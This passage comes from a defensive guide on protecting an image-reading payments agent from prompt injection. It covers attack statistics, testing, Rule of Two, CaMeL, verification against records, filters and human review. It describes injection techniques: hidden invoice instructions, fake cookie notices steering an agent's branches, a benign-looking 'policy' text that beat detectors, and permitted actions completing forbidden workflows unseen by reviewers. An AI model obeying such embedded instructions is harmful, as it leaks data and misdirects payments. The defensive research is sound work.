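The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. At p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 14% after 15 attempts and 63% after 100, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

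Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that fails against a particular agent will often fail again for the same reason. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have exceeded 99% by the 24th attempt, but it was only 78.6% by the 200th. In some situations, attacks apparently kept failing however often the attacker tried.

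Fable 5.1's browser results have the same pattern. Attackers succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%). If these successes had been spread independently across the 110 scenarios, they would have affected about 26. They affected only 10, because attackers tended to succeed several times in scenarios where the agent had a weakness.

The formula can therefore overstate the chance that a persistent attacker ever gets in. It also hides how bad things can get once one does. Take the wholesaler's 31 hostile images a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and consider two extremes:

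- Thirty-one unrelated people each send one image, with 31 different tricks. In about 27% of years at least one succeeds, and it is usually only one.
- One criminal sends all 31 images with the same trick. There is a 1% chance that the trick works on this agent, and if it does, it works every time. In 99% of years nothing happens, and in the remaining 1% the firm is hit 31 times.

Both cases average 0.31 successes a year, but in the second, the firm could run its agent for a decade without an incident and learn very little about the risk. Reality is probably closer to the second case than most people would guess, because criminals reuse methods that work. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and every agent with the same weakness will act on it.

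### What a test with no successes can prove

No attack succeeded in the 110 browser scenarios with safeguards on, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 3%, there would still be about a 3.5% chance (0.97¹¹⁰) of seeing no successes in 110 scenarios.

The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which a perfect result would be too lucky to believe. With the standard 95% interval, "too lucky" means a chance of 2.5%:

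(1 − p)¹¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/110) ≈ 3.3%

The test therefore rules out only rates above about 3.3%. The same calculation gives Saban's 2.6% for 0 out of 140. When the count is 0, dividing 3.7 by the number of cases approximates this limit.

The number of scenarios is a safer count than the number of attempts, because ten attempts at one scenario are largely the same test repeated. Using all 1,100 attempts would lower the limit to about 0.3%. The 3.3% limit applies to the share of scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts might get through.

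The calculation also assumes that the scenarios resemble what the agent will encounter. Anthropic's browser attacks came from testing an earlier model, Opus 4.7. If a firm's agent reads invoices, or if criminals develop new attacks, the 3.3% figure does not apply.

### The wholesaler's estimate

The wholesaler can use this evidence to see how much its estimate depends on its guesses. Each cell in the table below shows the expected number of successful attacks a year among 31,200 images.

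| Share of images that are hostile | 0.1% succeed | 1% succeed | 10% succeed | 25% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 3 | 31 | 78 |

The first column matches Fable 5.1's result for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. The last column matches Saban's rate for hostile text in messages, which is pessimistic here because those agents only began the attacker's task. The estimates range from one success every three centuries to more than one a week, so no single figure in this table is very reliable.

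The firm can rule out some rows by checking its old images. If someone compares 1,000 old invoices and photos with the firm's other records and finds nothing hostile, the true share of hostile images could still be as high as 0.37% by the shortcut above, or about 115 images a year. That result can rule out the bottom row but can't confirm the middle one. Old images may also be a poor guide, since criminals had little reason to write instructions for an agent that the firm didn't yet have.

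A single success rate for all hostile images would also be misleading, because an instruction has to make the model do something it shouldn't, whereas a faked photo only has to look like a broken plate. The next table lists the threats separately. All its inputs are assumptions, including a 90% success rate for false evidence and a $50,000 loss if an instruction succeeds, for instance because criminals get the supplier list and use it to send fake invoices.

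| Threat | Hostile images a year | Chance each succeeds | Successes a year | Loss each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an invoice or photo | 31 | 1% | 0.3 | $50,000 | $15,600 |
| Faked photo of damage (1 in 100 photos) | 72 | 90% | 65 | $60 | $3,900 |
| Real invoice with a changed bank account (1 in 10,000 invoices) | 2.4 | 90% | 2.2 | $1,200 | $2,600 |

The rarest event has the largest expected loss, almost entirely because of the $50,000 loss assumed for it. If a successful instruction could only redirect one average invoice, the expected loss in the first row would fall to about $370. The wholesaler probably knows more about that figure than about the other two inputs, because it can list what the agent can pay, send and look up.

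The estimate should also include errors that no attacker caused. At the earlier error rate of 0.5% per field, the wholesaler would make more than 250 wrong payments a year even after matching invoices to orders. Many would be only a few days early or late, but a firm that considers only attacks would overlook its most frequent errors.

### Testing the firm's own agent

Published rates were measured on other agents, and AgentHijack showed that the software around the model affects whether an attack does damage. A firm should therefore test its whole agent, with the model, instructions, image sizes and permissions it will have in use. The test copy should have a dummy bank connection and a mail server that delivers nothing, so that a successful attack does no harm.

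**Testers should define a successful attack before starting.** It should be something that happened outside the model, such as a payment in the queue or an email handed to the mail server. Recording attempts separately is useful because an agent that tries to send the supplier list and fails for lack of a login may cause harm after the next software update. Saban's planted markers are an easy way to catch leaks. The wholesaler could put an invented supplier with a unique account number in the test records and count any outgoing message containing that number as a successful attack.

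The test set should contain the kinds of image the firm handles. For the wholesaler, that means real invoices with a hostile instruction added in small print, faint type or a forged stamp, then printed and scanned as a supplier would. The set should also include both invoices with a changed bank account and faked photos of broken plates, since those are the attacks the wholesaler is most likely to receive. If the firm runs an open-weight model, it should hire someone who can compute adversarial images for that model.

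The test should include many genuine images, because a weak agent can look safe. GPT-4o did in Saban's study, where it completed none of the longer tasks even without an attack. The wholesaler needs to know how many genuine invoices its agent, with the same settings, pays correctly and how many it wrongly refuses.

The number of different cases a firm needs to test depends on the rate of harmful actions it wants to rule out. The figures below assume that no attack succeeds.

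| To show that the success rate is below | Different cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 |
| 5% | 72 |
| 1% | 368 |
| 0.1% | 3,688 |

If one of the 368 attacks succeeded, the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 1.5%. The attacks have to differ in more than the supplier's name, because 368 copies of the same trick count as one case. Each should also be run several times, since the model's output varies, but the repeats don't add to the count. Few firms could make the 3,688 different attacks needed to show a rate below 0.1%, so most can't show it by testing alone.

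A fixed set of images measures resistance only to known attacks. The firm should also give a skilled tester who did not build the agent a set number of attempts, let them revise the image after seeing each response, and report the success rate after 1, 10 and 50 attempts. It should hide some of the images from the developers until the end, because the developers may otherwise fix the agent only for the cases they have seen.

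**The test itself can be faulty.** Gray Swan discovered that some earlier tests of Claude models were labelled as run without extended reasoning but had used it because a default setting had changed. Saban lost a whole task because an account balance no longer matched the answer key. A simple precaution is to include a few attacks that should succeed, such as attacks on an older model with its protections off. If the detector detects none of them, the fault is probably in the test.

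The firm should run the test with its safeguards on, because that is how the agent will work, and again with them off, to learn how much the agent depends on them. The results replace the guesses in the wholesaler's table. If none of 368 varied instructions succeeds, the firm can use 1% as a cautious estimate of the success rate and expect at most about 0.3 successes a year from 31 similar attacks. The firm has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, accepts larger images or lets the agent look up something new.

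## Limiting what an image can make the agent do

Firms can't keep out every hostile or false image, and every model misreads some of them or follows instructions in them. But firms can design their agents so that these errors do little harm. A natural order is to list what the agent reads and can do, reduce what it can do, separate the part that reads from the part that acts, check readings against other records, and only then add filters.

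### List every image source and every power

The list of sources should show who could alter each image before the agent reads it. For the wholesaler's invoices, that means the supplier, a criminal in the supplier's mailbox, and anyone who can send a convincing email in the supplier's name. For the damage photos, it means the customer, who is often a stranger. The list is longer for a computer-use agent, because outsiders control every advertisement and message preview on its screen.

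The list of powers should cover everything the agent's login permits, which is often more than its instructions ask for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there. If the wholesaler gave its agent an ordinary accounts clerk's login, the agent might also be able to add new payees, even if nobody intended it.

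| Power | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|
| Schedule a payment | Yes, until the bank sends the money on the due date |
| Issue a refund | Rarely, once the customer has the money |
| Send an email | No |
| Add or change a payee, if the login allows it | Yes, but payments may go out before anyone notices |

Delaying an action can make it easier to undo. The wholesaler's agent schedules invoices for their due date instead of paying them on receipt, which gives the wholesaler up to 30 days to cancel a bad payment.

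*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests three tiers of control: light checks for reading, a quick confirmation for changes inside the user's own systems, and strict checks for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The tiers are sensible, but the paper's figures deserve little weight because it comes from a security company and cites the wrong work for the system it discusses.

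Listing the agent's powers takes some staff time and doesn't stop attacks by itself, but it shows which powers the firm can remove without losing anything. The main weakness is that people forget connections to other services. Gemini CLI leaked a calendar through a Zapier link that approved every action by default, and a list of the agent's own functions might have left out that link.

### Meta's Rule of Two

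Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns such a list into a test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes input that outsiders could have tampered with.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a job needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't run autonomously. A person, or some other reliable form of validation, has to check what it does.

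Meta reasons that a serious attack needs A, B and C together. In its example, an email assistant receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders (no A), runs in a test environment without real data (no B), or can write only to trusted recipients (no C).

The wholesaler's agent has all three properties: it reads strangers' images, has access to the payment system, and sends money and email. It has to read strangers' images because invoices and damage photos come from outsiders. But the firm can block the part that reads images from accessing the payment system, and it can allow payments and emails only to accounts and addresses already on file.

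In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule, which covers agents that change things as well as the theft of private data. His earlier test, the "lethal trifecta", covered only the theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile input and can change things may do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every system that matters, so an agent without it could act only somewhere isolated, such as a sandbox. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk".

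Under Ayzenberg's reading, a refund agent with no access to customer records still has all three properties, including B, because it can spend the firm's money.

Meta wrote the rule to prevent the worst results of prompt injection and says that following it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The rule also offers no particular protection against a faked photo. Following it reduces automation, and Meta acknowledges that it fits some popular uses badly, such as background jobs where human approval would be disruptive. Paying invoices without review is one of those jobs.

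### Separate reading from acting

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. One reads untrusted material but has no tools, while the other has the tools but receives only labels that stand for the material, such as "summary 1".

For a fixed job like paying invoices, ordinary code can replace the second model. A vision-language model without tools reads the scan and fills in a form with fixed fields for the supplier, order number, amount, due date and account number. The code rejects a form with an extra field, letters in the amount or an impossible date. If the form passes, the code determines the next step.

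The invoice described earlier has small print telling the agent to email out the supplier list. The reader may follow the instruction, but it can't send email, it doesn't have the list, and the form has no place for a message. If it writes the instruction in the amount field, the code rejects the form. This attack fails whichever model the firm uses and however well the attacker hides the words. An adversarial image that makes the reader output a command also fails, because the code never runs commands from the reader.

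A false account number still passes if it has the right length and is in the right field, and the code then sends the payment to that account. A forger may have changed the number on the scan, or the small print may have contained an instruction for the model reading the image to substitute another one.

The protection also depends on limiting what each field can contain. Suppose the firm adds a comments field, and another model that can send email later reads the comments to write a reply. An instruction in the image could then reach that model through the comments.

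These limits make the agent less flexible. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which 11 researchers deliberately limit agents so that they can't take on arbitrary tasks. For example, the wholesaler's code couldn't act on a supplier's reasonable request to split a bill into two payments, because the form has no field for it.

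There is good evidence that this loss makes agents somewhat safer. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted users' requests by how much they left open. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said. "Deal with whatever is in the inbox" is such a request, while "Pay this invoice" names the action and leaves only the details to the image.

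### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends the two-model design to jobs that nobody has programmed in advance. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out each line. When a line needs information from a document, the interpreter asks a second model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as a variable.
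3. The interpreter tags each variable with where it came from and who may read it. Anything worked out from a scan inherits the scan's tag.
4. Before each action, a policy written in advance checks the tags and allows or refuses the action.

For an invoice, the program might look like this:

```
scan = next_invoice()
bill = read(scan, [account, amount, due_date])
schedule_payment(bill.account, bill.amount, bill.due_date)
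```

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection that reaches the second model can only change the value of a variable. The image therefore cannot add a fourth line that sends an email.

The tags deal with a flaw that DeepMind's researchers found in the plain two-model design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can substitute another address. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the notes, so a policy can hold the email until the user approves the address.

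Such policies can block legitimate actions along with harmful ones. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. An invoice is an untrusted source for both, so the policy would block every honest payment as well as any to a forged account number. To pay anyone, the firm needs what researchers call endorsement, a trusted check that clears a value for use, such as finding the same account in the supplier file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports evidence that endorsement is crucial for certain tasks.

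Tests of CaMeL have found strong security, but they disagree about how much work it still gets done. The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with text attacks:

- Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% from CaMeL's original evaluation.
- In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system that the paper introduces, completed 59.
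- In *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with its policy checks on. The paper's own system completed roughly twice as many.

The two reruns come from researchers with rival systems, and SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup. Still, other strict designs have the same problem. *The LLMbda Calculus* cites a system called TypeGuard that completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

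CaMeL also requires someone to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code to handle that output before it exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found this documentation necessary for reasonable performance but describes it as a modest, one-time job. The policies require longer-term work, since someone has to write and maintain them.

The wholesaler can largely avoid this drawback because it has only two routine jobs. A programmer can write both plans once, so no model has to plan without seeing the documents. CaMeL makes more sense for a general office assistant, whose tasks change from one request to the next.

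Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before the first action. A firm could use it to reject any plan that schedules a payment before matching an order. The check is conservative when a plan contains loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

Less restrictive designs may keep more of the agent's usefulness. *Kairos* (2026) enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system. On a set of open-ended tasks, this cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, and the protected agent completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% for the unprotected agent. When attacks were present, though, the protected agent completed only 37.1% of users' tasks, compared with 55.5% without protection, so attackers may still stop a lot of work even if they can't steal anything.

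Those tasks come from *AgentDyn* (2026), which found that defenses can score higher on AgentDojo than on open-ended tasks. Meta SecAlign, the best defense in that comparison, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo and 53.4% on AgentDyn.

### CaMeL for agents that click

A planning model that never receives the screen has no information about where a button is or whether a cookie notice will cover it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a plan with many branches in advance. At each step, a separate vision-language model describes the screen. Another check tests the description against a question in the plan, such as whether a login page is open, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans averaged about 41 function calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo's simpler tasks.

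The researchers report that this design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 31 of 109 tasks, or 28%. A firm can let an agent try five times to change a font, but not to send a payment. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, which raises the cost.

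An attacker can't add an action to the plan, but a false screen can still make the agent take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. Another attack used computed pixels. The researchers tested defenses that compared the screenshot with the page's code or used other models as a second check, but versions of both attacks got past them.

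Policies like CaMeL's are hard to apply to clicks. A function called `schedule_payment` has a clear meaning, but the effect of a click 450 pixels across and 120 down depends on what is on the screen. A firm should therefore give its agent named functions wherever the software offers them, and allow clicking only in programs that offer no alternative.

### Check the reading against facts outside the image

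Separating reading from acting doesn't catch the false account number. The forger controls the whole image, so the firm has to check the number against a record that the forger can't edit.

The simplest solution is for the code to pay the account listed in the firm's own supplier file instead of the one on the invoice. It compares the two account numbers and holds the payment if they differ. This keeps a forged account number or a misread digit from redirecting a payment. At the earlier error rate of 0.5% per field, misreadings would hold up about 10 honest invoices a month. Invoices from suppliers that had really changed banks would also be held up. Neither the reader nor the code that pays invoices should be able to edit the supplier file.

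A criminal may ask the firm to change the account it has on file for a supplier. Before making the change, an employee should call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had, because a forged letter can include a false number. The call takes a few minutes. This check fails if the criminal has already changed the phone number on file or has help from someone at either company.

Checking invoices against purchase orders catches most wrong amounts and invoices for goods that nobody ordered. The firm can calculate the due date from the warehouse's delivery record and the payment terms on file instead of taking it from the image.

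A payee list and spending caps limit the damage when the other checks fail. They belong in the payment software or at the bank, where nothing the model writes can change them. A cap of $5,000 per payment would stop the $120,000 misreading even if there were no order to check the invoice against. Caps don't stop small frauds, but a daily cap limits the total loss from repeated attacks. The wholesaler pays about $120,000 on an average working day, so a daily cap of $150,000 would let through roughly $30,000 in extra payments before it blocked all further payments that day.

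Photos are harder to check. The wholesaler can use its own records to confirm that the customer bought the plate, and the carrier's records to confirm when it arrived. It can also look for earlier claims and send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. The carrier's date would have prevented the refund based on the delivery note marked 03/04. But none of these records shows whether the plate is broken.

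### What a signed payment mandate proves

Some payment schemes for AI agents build a record of the customer's permission into the payment. As announced in September 2025, Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a customer has authorized. When the customer is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and the customer signs to accept them. A customer who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as a product and a maximum price, and the agent may buy only what meets them. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate showing that an agent was involved.

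OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced another scheme that month. It gives the agent a payment token limited to a particular shop and amount, so a stolen token would be of little use elsewhere.

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key approved the terms and that nobody has changed them since. This can help settle a dispute about what the customer allowed. The signature doesn't prove that the goods exist or that an image used to make the purchase was accurate. If an agent misreads an account number and the customer signs the result, the money goes to the wrong account even though the signature is valid.

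These schemes mainly serve shoppers, whereas the wholesaler pays its suppliers by bank transfer, but it could still use two of their ideas. A finance manager could digitally sign the payee list and the caps, and the payment software could reject any altered version. Suppliers could also sign their invoices, as shops sign baskets. Unlike an ordinary scan, a signed invoice would show if a forger without the supplier's key had changed the bank account.

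### Filters, and attackers who adapt to them

The measures described so far limit the harm even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Filters, which are meant to block the attack itself, come last because they fail more often.

Some filters check incoming content for injections. One type, called a probe, is a small classifier that estimates whether an image or text contains an injection, based on the numbers a model computes internally while processing it. Building a probe requires access to those numbers, so only the developer of a closed model can build one for it. Other filters examine the screenshot itself or the words that OCR extracts.

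An action classifier compares the agent's proposed action with the user's request and blocks actions that don't fit. It can catch an attack that an incoming filter missed, because emailing a supplier list to a stranger is suspicious however the instruction arrived. It helps much less when a harmful action looks normal, such as a refund for a plate that isn't broken.

Anthropic's Auto Mode combines the two. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode on, compared with 3.7% without it. The headline is too optimistic, since a test of that size can't rule out a true success rate of nearly 3%. Willison describes a controlled study with 1,053 paid developers in which Auto Mode prevented the action under test in 89% of cases, far more than human review did.

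Filters also need to check the same image the model receives, because some text appears only after an image is shrunk. The firm should shrink each image once and use that copy for OCR, for the model and for any person who looks at it later. Raising the contrast before running OCR may help it find faint text. Both steps take little effort, but neither reveals pixel changes computed to mislead the model.

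Published results for filters can be misleading because developers often test them only on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let attackers adapt to 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get a model to break its rules. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed a text, checked the result and revised it. More than 500 people also competed to break defenses by hand. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The table shows some of the defenses against prompt injection.

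| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate model | Above 90 |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate model | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and compares its actions | 76, or 95 if the attacker knew the method |

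One successful text described a new company policy that required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. It contained no obvious threat and no command for the model to ignore its instructions. An invoice could include a similar sentence about payment procedure, and a filter strict enough to block it would probably block many legitimate invoices.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal may lack, including a lot of computing power and, in some tests, access to the detector's confidence score. They also used text, not images. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defense, because they are easy to install and stop some crude attacks. Willison doubts that reliable defenses will arrive soon and considers the Rule of Two the best practical advice in the meantime.

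*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to screenshots. It used pop-ups with ordinary messages, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, and a button that led to a page or download the attacker controlled. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into a fake login page, granted a permission or requested the file before the defense stopped it. The adaptive attacker knew how each defense worked and had up to ten tries at each page. These are the percentages for a computer-use agent.

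| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | – |
| WARD-2B, which classifies web page content | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| DeAction, which checks each proposed action | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| In-Context Defense, which gives the agent examples of safe reasoning | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in the screenshot | 24.3 | 78.3 |

Across all ten defenses, the adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. The agent used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which was easy to fool even with non-adaptive attacks, so a leading model might do much better. But some of the weakness comes from the screenshots, which don't show where a button leads, so a filter that checks only the image is missing the most important information.

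Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. It then stopped all the fixed attacks, but it wrongly flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 77% for an agent that also read the page's code. A filter with a similar error rate on invoices would hold up hundreds of legitimate payments a month.

Since Nasr and colleagues' paper, researchers have made adaptive testing easier. The only feedback Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo needs is whether each attack succeeded. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28%. It did not improve the success rate against Progent, which restricts the functions an agent may call. Developers have also put more emphasis on controlling actions, as in Anthropic's Auto Mode and OpenAI's guide. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully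 solved.

### The wholesaler's agent, redesigned

The wholesaler can now replace the single agent that read images, paid bills and wrote emails. Each invoice goes through these steps:

1. Software makes one copy of the scan at the size the model accepts. The filters, the reader and the archive all use this copy.
2. The reader has no tools and starts a new session for each invoice. It returns the supplier, order number, amount and account number.
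3. Code finds the supplier on file, compares the account numbers, matches the invoice to an open order, and checks that the firm hasn't already paid it.
4. The payment software pays the account on file if the payee list and the caps allow it. The date comes from the delivery record and the supplier's terms.
5. The mail software sends a standard confirmation to the address on file.

An invoice that fails a check waits for a person to review it. Under the earlier assumptions, about 235 invoices a month would wait, 200 because they have no order and 35 because of misread fields. That is about 12 each working day, plus any with real discrepancies. The staff time for these reviews is probably the main running cost, but the expected number of wrong payments made without review falls from 23 a month to about one.

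For damage photos, the model that reads the image outputs only what the item is and whether it looks broken. Code then checks the order, the carrier's delivery date and the customer's earlier claims. If the claim passes, the code refunds the original card, with a limit of $100 per claim and two refunds a year per customer. Replies use standard wording, and product facts such as a safe oven temperature come from the firm's database, not from a photo of a label.

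Under the new design, an image can no longer make the agent send out the supplier list. That leak accounted for most of the expected loss from hostile images in the earlier estimate. The design also prevents most of the loss from changed bank accounts. The loss from faked photos, $3,900 a year, may hardly change, which makes it the largest of the three.

Several risks remain:

- **Faked damage.** A customer can still submit a faked or computed photo for less than $100. The limit of two refunds a year restrains one customer but not a fraud ring with many accounts.
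- **Small overcharges.** If the order check tolerates a 2% difference, a dishonest supplier can add $24 to an average invoice.
- **A corrupted supplier file.** If a criminal gets a false account into the file, the code will pay it every time.
- **A plausible misreading.** The reader may return the wrong supplier or amount, and it may happen to fit an open order.
- **Delay.** An attacker can send images that fail the checks and fill the queue, so that honest suppliers wait for their money.
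- **Later changes.** Someone may add a comments field or let the reader search the supplier file. Either change could reopen a route that the redesign closed, so the firm has to update its list of sources and powers each time.

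## Deciding which actions a person must approve

The redesigned agent sends about 12 invoices to an employee for approval each working day and acts alone on everything else. If the wholesaler instead required an employee to approve every invoice and photo, the employee would face about 130 decisions a day, and the evidence on human reviewers suggests that they would soon approve many of them out of habit.

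### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What it can stop | Actions it suits | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The action itself | Rare ones with a large loss that nobody can undo | Changing a supplier's bank account, paying an invoice with no order |
| A delay in which someone can cancel | The action, if something raises an alarm in time | Ones that can wait | Scheduled payments |
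| After-the-fact checks on a sample | Repeats of the same error | Frequent ones with small losses | Refunds under $100 |
| No check | Nothing | Ones that other software already limits | Standard confirmations to addresses on file |

Course slides from UT Austin also sort an agent's actions by consequence and reversibility. They call for a person to approve the exact action before an agent sends an email, and for two people or an emergency procedure before it deletes data. Under the email rule, someone at the wholesaler would approve up to 2,000 payment confirmations a month. The wholesaler can reasonably skip this approval because its software fixes the wording and address of each confirmation, so an image can influence little in the email.

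A delay helps only if a person or system checks the action during the wait. The wholesaler's payments wait up to 30 days, so a duplicate invoice or a call from a supplier may expose a bad payment before it goes out. An employee could also spend ten minutes each morning reviewing a list of the next day's payments, with the unusual ones at the top.

As people use agents more, they seem to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This works for a programmer at a screen, but nobody is there to interrupt an agent that schedules payments overnight. Delaying the payments until morning gives the firm a similar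 chance to stop them.

A person can also approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes this option for tasks with dozens of actions, because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Approving a plan protects less against bad images, since the person approves it before the agent has read them. For example, a person could reasonably approve the plan "Pay today's invoices" without knowing that one of the invoices is forged.

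For long tasks on a screen, asking users to confirm an agent's work partway through may be better than asking only at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, used a model of how people find and repair an agent's mistakes to choose when to ask. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the confirmations partway through, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

### What a reviewer doesn't see

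A reviewer can stop a harmful action only if something about it looks wrong. A person who opens the original photo can't see words that appear only in the shrunken copy. Similarly, a manager who approves a payment for cartons doesn't see the separate email that leaks the supplier list.

Sometimes an agent's request for approval looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user allows that recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

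*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

A payment prompt can be just as uninformative. If it shows "Pay invoice 1187, $1,200?" and the agent read both numbers from the scan, the reviewer has nothing to compare them with.

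### How often people catch a harmful action

Four studies from 2026 measured this in different ways:

- For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.
- Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful.
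- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that still passed the visible checks.
- Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do tasks such as choosing a job candidate from CVs, using an agent that an attacker had compromised. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

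| Study | Condition | Harm caught or noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous request among routine ones | 13.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description of the action | 45.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | User's restriction, exact action and its consequence | 75.8 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Faults with no visible warning | 39.4 |
| Li and colleagues | One-time disclaimer | 8.6 |
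| Li and colleagues | Alert that interrupted the task | 25.0 |

The reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study had no other task, and half of what they saw was harmful. Harmful requests are rare in a real queue, so Anthropic's test is closer to real conditions. Its testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

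Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing a visible failure seemed to make them more attentive, but only briefly. They caught 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then a faultless task.

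Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated result and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine experiments that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it used specialists doing familiar work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the task.

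That is some reason to expect more from an accounts clerk than from a stranger, but expertise alone may not be enough. Li and colleagues found that, among people who saw only the disclaimer, technical professionals noticed the attack slightly less often than everyone else (6.8% compared with 9.6%).

Oversight helps in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people either used manipulative websites themselves or watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent using them. The agent with a human overseer avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than people working alone, and two less often. The overseers often succeeded by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. They reported noticing fewer manipulations than when they did the tasks themselves.

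### The case for automated approval, and the case against

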